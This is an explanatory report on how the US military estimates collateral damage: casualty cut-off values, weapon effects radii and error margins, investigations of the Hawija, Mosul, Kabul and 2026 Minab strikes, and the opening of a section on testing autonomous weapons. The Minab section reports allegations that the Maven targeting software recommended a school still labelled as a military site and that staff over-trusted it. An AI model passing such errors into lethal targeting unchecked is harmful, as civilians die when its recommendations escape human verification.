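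The legal test also covers damage to civilian property, while the casualty estimate counts only people. A night strike that wrecked the empty market would have a casualty estimate of zero, but the commander would still have to weigh the loss of the stalls. The threshold applies to each target separately, however many strikes a campaign includes.

The Joint Chiefs warn commanders that any strike analysed at Level 5 carries a significant risk of collateral damage, even if the call is low.

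### How the number has varied

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a cell for Predator drone operations in 2001, traces the thresholds to a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October that year. He told Defense Daily that his team had identified Omar leaving a house in Kandahar with four others. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. A lawyer at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the region, said they could be civilians and stopped the strike, and Omar drove away.

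Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance. Gersten says a commander with a limit of six who expected four casualties could then go ahead without an argument. On this account, the limits were meant to make some strikes easier to approve as well as to restrain others. This is one participant's recollection two decades later, and Gersten clearly resented the lawyers' role.

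The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Around 2005, according to McNeal, planned strikes in Iraq still needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or higher if planners expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, one expected civilian casualty was enough to require this approval, although some reports said that the Secretary had later delegated the authority to the head of Central Command. The 2015 text treats an estimate equal to the threshold as low, so "30 or more" corresponds to a threshold of 29 in that text.

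During much of the Obama administration, including the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the threshold for most targets was zero. Commanders relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. The threshold could also depend on the target. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in that campaign, said that it was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander but would have been 30 for a strike on Osama bin Laden.

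When Gersten needed a threshold of 14 or 15 for a strike, he asked for it, sometimes waking General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, in the middle of the night. He said Austin told him to use his judgment "100 times out of 100". In these cases, Gersten could exceed the existing threshold if he asked first. The threshold may still have prevented some strikes because officers didn't bother to ask permission, but Gersten's account can't show how many.

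### Why the Pentagon dropped it

The Defense Department told Defense Daily in 2021 that it had stopped using cutoff values in 2018 because it had not found them "effective or useful". Version C of the instruction removed them from the methodology. The comparison at the end of Level 5 is therefore probably the most outdated rule in the 2015 text.

Supporters of a numerical threshold for expected civilian casualties believe it makes commanders think about civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, called it a "forcing mechanism" for discussing what harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that air forces are too far removed from the people on the ground to do without such checks. He said there was strong evidence that lower thresholds lead to less civilian harm. That is plausible,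 but commanders may also ask for higher thresholds in battles that are already more dangerous for civilians, such as the fight for Mosul. Simply comparing civilian harm under higher and lower thresholds would then exaggerate the threshold's effect.

Gersten mainly objected that a fixed number can't account for the confusion and speed of combat, and that commanders spend their careers learning to make these decisions. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, criticised the threshold of zero in particular, saying it went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His argument is weaker against a threshold of 5 or 15, and weaker still if senior officers grant exceptions quickly. Garlasco thought the number was of little use unless the military could trust the casualty estimate being compared with it.

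Some journalists and human rights organisations called the cutoff value a war crime. Graham (2018) argues in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* that this charge fails because of the mental element required for a crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Even if the charge fails, a threshold may not protect civilians.

### What is known about the present rule

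Since 2025, approval seems to have moved further down the chain of command. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the Trump administration had lowered the authorisation level for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. The administration also ended a programme, launched in 2022, that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the administration may partly restore the programme.

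A lower authorisation level doesn't show whether current orders contain a casualty number. Orders for a particular operation could include one even if the general methodology does not. An outside tester who wants to use a threshold therefore has to choose it, and that choice can determine whether a strike passes. For example, a daytime strike on the command post with a delay fuze violates the "night attack only" restriction at a threshold of 5, but passes at a threshold of 15 because the restriction no longer applies.

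## Where do the effects radii come from, and what do they promise?

The effects radii come from the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which has been the US military's central source of data on weapon effects since 1968. It issues new tables every year. At Levels 1 to 3, a person standing in the open at the edge of the radius should have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, a building at the edge should suffer almost no structural damage from blast. These standards are public, but the radii are not, so the distances below are again invented.

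### From test explosions to tables

The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the tables are based on weapon tests, combat observations, and physics-based computer models. They acknowledge that all three contain some variability.

Estimating the probability of injury from a test explosion takes a good deal of judgment. Humphrey, See and Faulkner (2008), in *A Methodology to Assess Lethality and Collateral Damage for Nonfragmenting Precision-Guided Weapons*, describe tests of a bomb with a carbon-fibre case, designed to produce very few fragments. The team carried out five static detonations in Florida and 11 tests with F-15E aircraft in New Mexico. They surrounded the explosions with full-weight mannequins, gel and wooden dummies, and torso-sized cylinders fitted with pressure sensors.

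The team needed rules for scoring the mannequins' injuries. If the blast threw a mannequin ten feet or more, they counted the injury as lethal. A distance between five and ten feet counted as severe. To judge burns, they first studied the effects on butchered pigs. They had planned to predict lung injuries from the pressure readings, but the data were corrupted. They recorded damage from flying debris but left it out of the scores because it was too unpredictable. They gave a mannequin with several injuries the score of the worst one, but could not settle whether several equally bad injuries should count as something worse. The weapon was unusual, because conventional warheads injure people mainly with fragments, which testers can track with cameras and X-rays.

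No test programme can cover every combination of warhead, fuze, soil and building, so models have to fill the gaps. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapon testing, reports on the group's work each year. In its fiscal 2023 report, DOT&E says the group checks detailed simulations against test data, then bases the faster models in the planners' software on those simulations. An error in a detailed simulation can therefore end up in a collateral damage estimate.

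The group also collects records of real strikes, partly to check its tools. In fiscal 2023 it gathered more than 90,000 records from three regional commands, though this is not the number of strikes.

The group revises the tables as the evidence changes. It added radii for proximity and point-detonation fuzes in fiscal 2022, according to DOT&E, and completed an update in fiscal 2023 that reduced the tables' error margins. A smaller margin could change a collateral damage estimate from high to low for the same bomb and the same house next to the target. A tester who obtains real radii should record which year's table they come from. In fiscal 2025 the group supplied partner countries with tools and data, including radius tables, according to DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*.

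### Total error

A radius has to allow for weapons that land in the wrong place. The Joint Chiefs distinguish two errors and state both at the 90 percent level:

- Delivery error (CE90) is the radius of a circle around the aimpoint in which 90 percent of the weapons should land.
- Target location error (TLE90) is the radius of a circle around the target's recorded coordinates that contains its true position 90 percent of the time.

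Total error (TE90) is the root sum square of the two:

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If the delivery error is 6 metres and the location error is 8 metres, the total is √(36 + 64) = 10 metres. Adding them would give 14 metres, which is too large because the errors are not always large and in the same direction. The root sum square is exact if the errors are independent and each follows a circular bell curve.

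The tabulated radius combines total error with the distance at which the warhead's effects fall to the permitted level. The Joint Chiefs give no formula for combining them, but the simplest would be to add them. If the risk of debris from the delay-fuzed bomb in the earlier example fell to 10 percent at 107 metres, adding 10 metres of total error would give 117 metres. The group rounds its values up, which could explain the 120 metres in the example.

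If the radius is a sum, the 10 percent standard is not quite a limit on the overall risk. Take a person standing 117 metres from the aimpoint. In 90 percent of deliveries, the bomb explodes at least 107 metres away from them, and their risk is no more than 10 percent. In the other 10 percent it could explode closer. Even if every one of those misses caused a serious wound, the overall risk would be at most:

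(0.9 × 0.10) + (0.1 × 1.00) = 0.19

The true figure should be much lower, because most bombs land well inside the 10-metre circle and many of the large misses are in directions away from the person. But the calculation shows that "90 percent" and "10 percent" describe different things, and a tester shouldn't treat either as the chance that a strike harms someone. Total error also excludes the chance that the target is the wrong building.

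### The 10 percent standard

The standard for Levels 1 to 3 is a less than 10 percent chance that fragments or another primary cause of damage will seriously wound a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform on open, rolling terrain.

The radius depends on what counts as a "serious" injury. In the 2015 glossary, a serious injury incapacitates a person and requires treatment at a medical facility. Humphrey and colleagues define the radius by a 10 percent chance of a "serious/lethal" wound, one that would kill within four hours without competent medical care. They took this definition from common usage among targeting specialists because the standard US planning software did not define the term directly. Far fewer injuries meet this definition than the glossary's, so the same 10 percent would produce a smaller radius. A tester who uses the percentage therefore also has to specify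 the injury.

The standard also applies to each person, not to the strike as a whole. If 20 traders stood at the edge of the hazard area, the standard would allow an average of almost two serious wounds. The analyst would still rate the strike low and count no casualties.

### The 1 percent standard

The Joint Chiefs word the Level 4 standard in two ways. The main description of the methodology gives it as less than 1 percent fractional structural damage from blast, which limits how much of the building the blast damages. Two appendices give it as less than 1 percent *probability* of fractional structural damage, which limits how likely damage is.

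If the fraction refers to floor area, the first version allows damage to less than 20 square feet of the 2,000-square-foot house near the command post. The second allows damage in fewer than one strike in 100 at that distance, but doesn't limit how severe that damage can be. A simulated strike could pass one version and fail the other.

Neither version gives the probability that someone in the house is hurt. The Joint Chiefs assume that people indoors are injured or killed mainly by blunt trauma, when the structure collapses or debris hits them. It is reasonable to infer that people in an almost undamaged building should be mostly safe, but this depends on how much debris, such as window glass, a blast can throw around without seriously damaging the structure.

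In 2015 the Joint Chiefs admitted that the effects of secondary debris "have not been characterized", although operations had shown it to be a significant hazard to noncombatants. Humphrey and colleagues had reported in 2008 that no reliable model could predict these effects for all kinds of target.

In fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, the coordinating group tested munitions buried under a two-storey building at Aberdeen, Maryland, as part of a programme to measure the mass, speed and spread of building debris. The data help to improve the planners' software, and DOT&E describes one part of that software as aligned with version E of the instruction. The 2015 admission is therefore probably out of date in part. But these tests seem to deal mainly with debris from the building above the bomb, and may provide less information about what the blast does inside the house next door.

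People outside the house have less protection. Someone standing beside it, 60 metres from the aimpoint, is inside the 120-metre Level 3 radius, so their risk of a serious wound could be above 10 percent even though the estimate is Level 4 low.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list the situations that the methodology does not cover. The main ones are below, with the reasons they give.

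| Not covered | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Malfunctions, unknown delivery errors, and operators' changes to delivery tactics | The methodology assumes that weapons work as designed and arrive as planned |
| Unpredictable passers-by and traffic | Nobody can forecast their presence with reasonable certainty |
| Secondary explosions, such as a weapons cache or a military fuel tank | Nobody can consistently measure or predict them |
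| Most direct-fire weapons | The danger comes from the spread of the rounds, not the explosion |
| Differences in terrain and soil | The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil |
| Cluster weapons after Level 3 | They carry a greater risk of unexploded munitions, and planners have few ways to reduce the harm |
| Rocket-assisted and extended-range shells after Level 3 | They have much larger ballistic errors and are riskier in urban areas |

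The first exclusion, weapon failure, is separate from total error, which covers the ordinary scatter of weapons that work. A bomb whose guidance fails may land hundreds of metres off target, and no radius in the tables allows for that. The methodology also doesn't account for a pilot changing the planned delivery because of something over the target.

Secondary explosions can cause damage beyond the radius. If the command post has rockets hidden in its basement, the damage depends on the rockets as well as the bomb. Commanders are supposed to consider this additional risk, but the analyst cannot give them a numerical estimate of it.

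The terrain assumption affects the 10 percent standard. The Joint Chiefs warn that on flat, open ground the true radius can be "significantly higher" than the one in the table. On rougher or softer ground, folds and soil probably stop some of the fragments. A school just outside the tabulated radius on a hard, flat plain may therefore have less protection than a low call implies.

A simulator can include some of what the analyst leaves out, such as a guidance failure or a family on the road. For these cases, the tester needs a failure condition based on where people are when the weapon explodes, because the original call did not account for these events.

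### Which assumptions are conservative?

The Joint Chiefs call the methodology's description of risk "conservative", and several of its assumptions make the radii larger. For each guided warhead, the group uses the error of the least accurate guidance system that can carry it. For cluster weapons, it uses the widest spread of the small munitions. The reference person is standing in light clothing, which makes them easier to injure than someone lying down in a thick coat.

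Other assumptions understate the danger or could err in either direction. For unguided bombs, the group uses an average error for each type of aircraft. If the error is 40 metres under some release conditions and 80 under others, an average of 60 is too small for the second case. Using an average value for "unknown" structures and fixed-target accuracy for moving targets can understate the danger in the same way.

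Outsiders can't tell how far these assumptions cancel out, because the numbers needed are restricted. The claim that the radii are conservative is plausible for a working guided bomb, a fixed target and ordinary houses on soft, rolling ground. It is much less certain for an unguided bomb near a flimsy building, or for any weapon on flat, hard ground.

### Limits for troops and test ranges

The US military sets a stricter limit for its own troops than for civilians. Humphrey and colleagues define the risk estimation distance as the distance at which a person's probability of injury is no more than 0.1 percent, given their posture and warning time. That is a hundredth of the 10 percent used for civilians.

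The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The Army has calculated some of its troop distances for a soldier lying down in winter clothing and a helmet, and counted only wounds that would stop the soldier from taking part in an assault within five minutes. A standing civilian in light clothes would be at greater risk at the same distance. A unit can also accept the risk and call for fire closer to its own position than the troop distance.

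For Army mortars and howitzers firing ordinary shells, cutting a soldier's risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent has typically required standing 1.5 to 4 times as far away. If the same ratios held for the bomb in the example, its 120-metre radius would grow to between 180 and 480 metres, and the market, 140 metres from the aimpoint, would be inside the hazard area.

A larger radius for civilians would require casualty estimates for more strikes or rule out weapons that the mission needs. But one could argue that civilians need it, because soldiers usually know that a strike is coming and can lie down or take cover, while civilians often can't.

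Research on injuries may widen the gap. DOT&E reports that the military has developed an initial model of the risk of brain injury from large blasts, with verification and validation planned for fiscal 2026. The work is part of the collateral damage programme, but its stated use is to inform decisions about fire close to friendly troops.

Peacetime limits are stricter still. US test ranges share a risk standard, the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), and two older sources show the rough scale of such limits. Keese and Barton's *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis*, from the end of the 1980s, reported that Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, had long used one in a million as the maximum casualty probability for people not involved in its hazardous tests. The launch rules in the Code of Federal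 Regulations (2010) set the same limit for each hazard that a rocket launch posed to any individual member of the public.

| Standard | Person at risk | Harm | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels 1 to 3 (2015) | Person standing in the open | Serious wound | Under 1 in 10 |
| Risk estimation distance (as defined in 2008) | Friendly soldier | Injury | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sandia tests (late 1980s) | Non-participant | Casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
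| Rocket launches (2010) | Member of the public | Casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 per hazard |

The launch rules also limited the total risk to the public from each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and distant blast) to 0.00003 expected casualties per launch. At Level 5 of the collateral damage procedure, by contrast, the analyst rounds the expected casualties from a strike up to a whole number.

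A launch operator can postpone a flight with little effect on anyone's safety, but cancelling a strike may leave an enemy free to attack. That is a reason to accept more risk in war, though it doesn't show that 10 percent is the right amount. The Joint Chiefs bar the methodology from live-fire training, on or off an approved range, because it allows more risk than is acceptable in training. The same reasoning applies to live tests of an autonomous weapon. A tester could use an effects radius to decide whether a simulated strike has failed, but would need the range's safety rules to decide how far away people must stand when a real warhead explodes.

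## How well have the estimates matched what strikes did?

No published study seems to compare a large set of collateral damage estimates with what each strike did. The public evidence consists of one set of summary figures, a few reviews of civilian casualties, and investigations of strikes that went badly wrong. It suggests that the worst failures come from errors in what the analyst takes as given, above all the identity of the target. There is much less evidence on whether the radii and casualty calculations are accurate.

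### The record for planned strikes

The most favourable figures come from McNeal. He reports that civilian casualties occurred in less than 1 percent of the pre-planned operations in which Central Command followed the methodology. He divides those incidents by cause:

| Cause | Share of incidents | Does the estimate address it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed positive identification | 70 percent | No, the analyst takes the target's identity as given |
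| Weapon malfunction | 22 percent | No, the methodology assumes that weapons work |
| A decision that the military advantage outweighed the expected harm | 8 percent | Yes |

If 100 out of 10,000 operations had harmed civilians, 70 of those would have involved a misidentified target, 22 a faulty weapon, and only 8 a commander who expected the casualties and accepted them. McNeal considers this record "remarkably good" and concludes that the harm is usually unintentional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make a similar point in their 2015 footnote on misidentified targets, though both claims probably draw on the military's own records.

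In the Lawfare post, McNeal gives neither the number of operations nor the years they cover. The three causes also add up to 100 percent, so no share is left for estimates that were simply wrong, as might happen when a family walks past at the wrong moment or debris flies beyond the radius. Either such cases were very rare or they were counted under another cause. Judging how accurate the radii are requires data on those cases.

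The figures cover planned strikes, so they leave out some of the most dangerous ones. According to McNeal, from June 2009 all air-to-ground operations in Afghanistan were pre-planned unless troops needed emergency support or a pilot was acting in self-defence. One special operations task force found that civilian casualties were more likely when aircraft supporting troops struck compounds. Its commander restricted these strikes, the number of incidents fell sharply, and the NATO-led force later applied the lesson across the country. A success rate for planned strikes is therefore weak evidence about strikes on targets that appear without warning.

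Even for planned strikes, a low casualty rate doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. When an estimate is high, planners often change the bomb, wait until night or cancel. If they postpone the strike near the open-air market because they expect 12 casualties by day, nobody learns whether the true number would have been 2 or 40. A method that exaggerated every estimate tenfold could have an excellent safety record while leading planners to cancel some strikes that would have harmed nobody.

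### Calls to check the estimates

Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* describes two calls for the military to validate its estimation tools and processes with real-world data. The first came in the Joint Staff's 2010 Joint Civilian Casualty Study. The second came in a 2018 follow-up, *Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers*, co-written by Larry Lewis, who had worked on the 2010 study. The need for a second call suggests that the military had not done enough in the eight years between them. The strike records that the munitions group has collected since then could help, but they may show where a bomb landed without showing who was hurt.

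In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), a review that Congress had ordered, Michael McNerney and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found that military intelligence concentrates on the enemy, which leaves few resources for understanding the civilians nearby. That makes it harder to predict civilian harm before a strike and to discover it afterwards.

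Checking the Level 5 arithmetic could be fairly simple in principle. Suppose analysts estimated 0.5 casualties, before rounding, for each of 200 strikes. If the estimates are right on average, the strikes should cause about 100 casualties in total. A count of 95 would be close enough to be reassuring, but 300 would suggest that the estimates were too low. The check has to use the unrounded figures, because rounding each estimate up to 1 would double the expected total to 200.

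Levels 1 to 4 produce no casualty number, so investigators would have to count how often strikes rated low for collateral damage hurt civilians. They would need to visit the sites of a sample of all strikes, including those nobody had complained about. They would also have to separate strikes in which a working weapon hit the right target from the rest. Otherwise, an error in a target list would look like an error in the radius tables.

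### Hawija, Mosul and Kabul

Investigations of single strikes can't show how often estimates are wrong, but they can show which part of the process failed. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood. Estimates of civilian deaths start at about 70.

The aircraft hit the intended building, and the bombs worked. The result differed from the estimate because of the secondary explosion, which the 2015 instruction, issued six months later, leaves out of the estimate. That omission is reasonable when rockets are hidden in a basement, since planners can't model what they don't know about, but it is much harder to defend for a bomb factory, where the explosives are the reason for the strike. In January 2025 a Dutch commission chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister,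 criticised the Netherlands for relying too heavily on American information about the target.

A second explosion is also central to the dispute over a US strike in the al-Jadida district of Mosul on 17 March 2017. An aircraft dropped one 500-pound-class guided bomb on a building to kill two Islamic State snipers. The planners expected it to damage part of the upper floor, but the whole building collapsed. Central Command's investigation, published that May, put the death toll at at least 105 civilians, most of whom had been sheltering inside without the planners' knowledge.

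The investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building, but residents disputed this. If the residents were right, the bomb itself did far more damage than the planners had predicted, which would be direct evidence of an error in modelling weapon effects. On either account, the Level 1 search for civilians had missed more than 100 people at the target.

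In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a US drone crew tracked a white Toyota for hours, believing its driver was preparing an attack on the airport. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called the strike "righteous". Journalists traced Ahmadi's movements, and the military admitted the mistake on 17 September.

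The main failure was positive identification. The strike was aimed at an innocent man's car, and even a perfect estimate of the weapon's effects radius could not have corrected that. The search for collateral objects also failed. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported that video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the strike. The child would have needed protection even if the driver had been a militant. The inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war.

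### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, hit the school, which stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

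The change was visible from above. CNN describes a 2016 image that shows a fence and a separate entrance, and a December 2025 image that shows dozens of people in the school's courtyard. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a New York Times investigation, adds that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the building had three public entrances.

CNN's sources said that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start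 of the war.

If this account is right, the strike failed at the first and third steps of Level 1, where someone must confirm what the target is and that it is a valid military one. The later steps could not have corrected the mistake, because in them an analyst looks for schools *near* the target, and here the school was the target. The estimate would have been worthless even if every distance was correct and every neighbouring building was outside the radius. If planners had aimed at the base with the school correctly marked, the school would have been a collateral object less than about 90 metres away.

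The 2015 rule gives a more specific reason for concern, because it requires analysts to warn the commander if they have no image less than 90 days old. The December 2025 imagery was at most 89 days old on the day of the strike, so at least one image was recent enough. It is not publicly known whether the analysts had it, or whether the current version of the instruction keeps the rule.

Wes Bryant, formerly the senior targeting adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack was a failure of fundamental targeting standards. He said forces commonly relied on outdated imagery, but that images and initial intelligence were only the start of the work on a target.

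#### What officials have confirmed

The evidence for US responsibility is strong, though the administration has not directly accepted blame. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters that an initial internal investigation found US forces were likely responsible. In May, the head of Central Command called the case "complex" on the grounds that the school was on an active cruise missile base. That account is hard to reconcile with the wall and the separate entrance, though it may explain how the error began.

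The Associated Press (2026), citing a US official, reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab (Naharnet, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission described the school as "clearly identifiable".

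The Pentagon had still not published its own findings on the Minab strike by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Representative Jason Crow had asked for a release date by 26 October. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. President Trump told Fox News in the summer that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

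#### What people allege about AI

The role of artificial intelligence is much less certain. The most detailed allegations come from Bloomberg's sources in the internal review, as relayed by EconoTimes. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for combining intelligence and recommending targets, then included it among the first day's targets. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

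In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing tools were to blame. According to The Jerusalem Post, the investigators considered this unlikely at that point. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. People could have left the wrong label in a database, and Maven could then have passed it on faster than anyone checked it. In that case, the software would not have caused the error but might have made it harder to catch.

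Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they may seem. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said Maven helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons, but they were talking about the campaign as a whole. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, but that was his own assessment, and the inquiry's findings were still unpublished.

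### How the military is supposed to learn from a strike

After a strike, the US military carries out a battle damage assessment, which Cohen describes as having three stages. The first two deal with basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

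These questions don't cover whether the collateral damage estimate was right. At Minab, the missiles destroyed the building at the chosen coordinates, so a physical assessment might record a success. To learn from the strike, someone also has to compare the predicted civilian harm with the actual harm and trace the difference to its cause. A wrong label should lead to a correction in the target database. If everything else was right but debris injured people outside the radius, the munitions group should be told. If a house held ten people and the density table predicted two, the regional command should revise its figures.

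According to Cohen's sources, the military completed the first two stages of assessment for the Minab strike within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, an omission the sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control" and feared a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment undercut the president's claim that US strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. The DIA's director later lost his job.

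A US official, however, told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible error. One of Cohen's sources replied that both reviews could have gone ahead together. Outsiders can't determine the motive. But the sources also said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. If so, those commanders did not receive information that might have prevented a similar mistake.

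#### Staff and funding losses

The Pentagon had been building a permanent system for this kind of learning. Its August 2022 plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, evaluated the results in May 2026. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to finish, the department had not fully completed any.

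Some of the delay predates the Trump administration. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. In February 2025, a senior policy official and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Secretary of Defense had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if the programme was over. One regional or functional command said it had shed most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

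The losses affected several parts of the process:

| Part of the system | Its purpose | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data platform | Standard reports and storage for incidents of civilian harm | Due on 1 October 2025. The Army stopped paying for it after three of five preliminary releases |
| Steering committee | Direction and oversight | Seven meetings from December 2022 to December 2024, then none by September 2025 |
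| Center of Excellence | Expertise and analysis for the commands | Lost many staff and leaders |
| Red-team training | Independent challenge to plans, partly to avoid misidentified targets | The Army stopped funding the instructors |

Losing the red teams may hurt the accuracy of strikes the most. Their job was to question the identification of a target before the attack, and failed identification accounts for 70 percent of McNeal's incidents. The data platform might have helped after strikes by giving the commands one format for recording harm. But it covered only incidents of harm, and a full check of the estimates would also need data on strikes that hurt nobody, including those for which analysts had predicted casualties.

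The DoD Inspector General also found that commands needed common standards for positive identification and better training on cognitive bias. The Joint Staff was supposed to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty, but the Inspector General thought its work might not meet the plan's intent. Without standard terms, one person can report that a building is "probably a barracks" and another can treat it as a confirmed target.

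The evaluation was not about Minab and does not show that the cuts caused the strike. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the school's site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Joint Staff and command officials had warned the Inspector General more generally that losing these people and funds would increase the risk of civilian casualties.

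The Pentagon disputes part of this account. The Vice Director of the Joint Staff said that the department continued to meet its legal requirements and that the steering committee had judged one objective complete. He asked the Inspector General to delete several criticisms, including those of the committee's guidance and tracking. The Inspector General replied that the Vice Director had supplied no further evidence. The department's policy chief partly agreed with the recommendations but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law.

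On 31 July 2024, the same day as the latest known version of the collateral damage instruction, the Joint Chiefs issued a separate instruction on reducing and responding to civilian harm. That September, the Joint Staff updated its targeting doctrine with lessons from earlier cases. These documents may still be in force, but carrying them out takes people and data.

### Counting the casualties

Testing the estimates requires a reliable count of the people harmed, and official counts can be far too low. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in about one strike in 157.

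That official rate is close to McNeal's figure of less than 1 percent, although his covers pre-planned operations in an earlier period. Khan and Gopal studied particular areas, not a random sample of the whole campaign, so their rate may not apply elsewhere. But the gap is too large to dismiss. If the military detected one harmful strike in ten, a true rate of 6 percent would appear in its records as 0.6 percent.

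Undercounting can also distort the data on what causes civilian deaths. When a crew kills civilians it has mistaken for fighters, its first report is likely to count them as fighters. The Kabul strike might have stayed on record as a success if reporters had not gone to Ahmadi's house. The true share of incidents caused by misidentification could therefore be higher than 70 percent.

Independent investigators have to check local figures too, because these can be too high. The published counts for Minab vary:

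| Source | Reported dead |
| --- | --- |
| Iranian state media, as Naharnet reports | 168 |
| Iranian officials, as Stewart and Zengerle report | More than 175 children and teachers |
| Minab's prosecutor, revised in April 2026 | 156, including a six-month-old fetus |
| UN fact-finding mission, as EconoTimes reports | 157, including 123 children |

The monitoring group Airwars (2026) also arrived at a minimum of 157 dead, 123 of them children, in its October update. Its researchers identified all of them by name and reconstructed family trees to group siblings and link children to parents who had also died. They counted names supplied by government officials only if an independent source confirmed them. This work is slow, but later investigators can check the count. A pre-strike estimate would also need to count the injured, because the methodology treats them as casualties. Airwars found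 reports of at least 95 injured.

The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran after the war began. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that a "comprehensive assessment" had found no link to US munitions in 38 of the 39 cases, all except Minab. For one of those 38, Airwars (2026) found that every source that identified an attacker blamed the United States and Israel. Cooper's denial could be correct, since Israel was also bombing Iran, but outsiders would need to know where US weapons landed to check it.

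## What do current testing rules for autonomous weapons count as failure?

US policy on autonomous weapons counts an attack on the wrong target as a failure. That matters because misidentified targets caused 70 percent of the incidents in McNeal's figures. The policy also counts "unacceptable" collateral damage as a failure, but it sets no numerical limit on that damage or on how often a weapon may hit the wrong target.

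The policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The details below come from the 2023 version, which may be out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research organisation CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December.

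The update could weaken the rules on testing. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if the new version compressed testing or sped up fielding.

### Failure and "unintended engagement"

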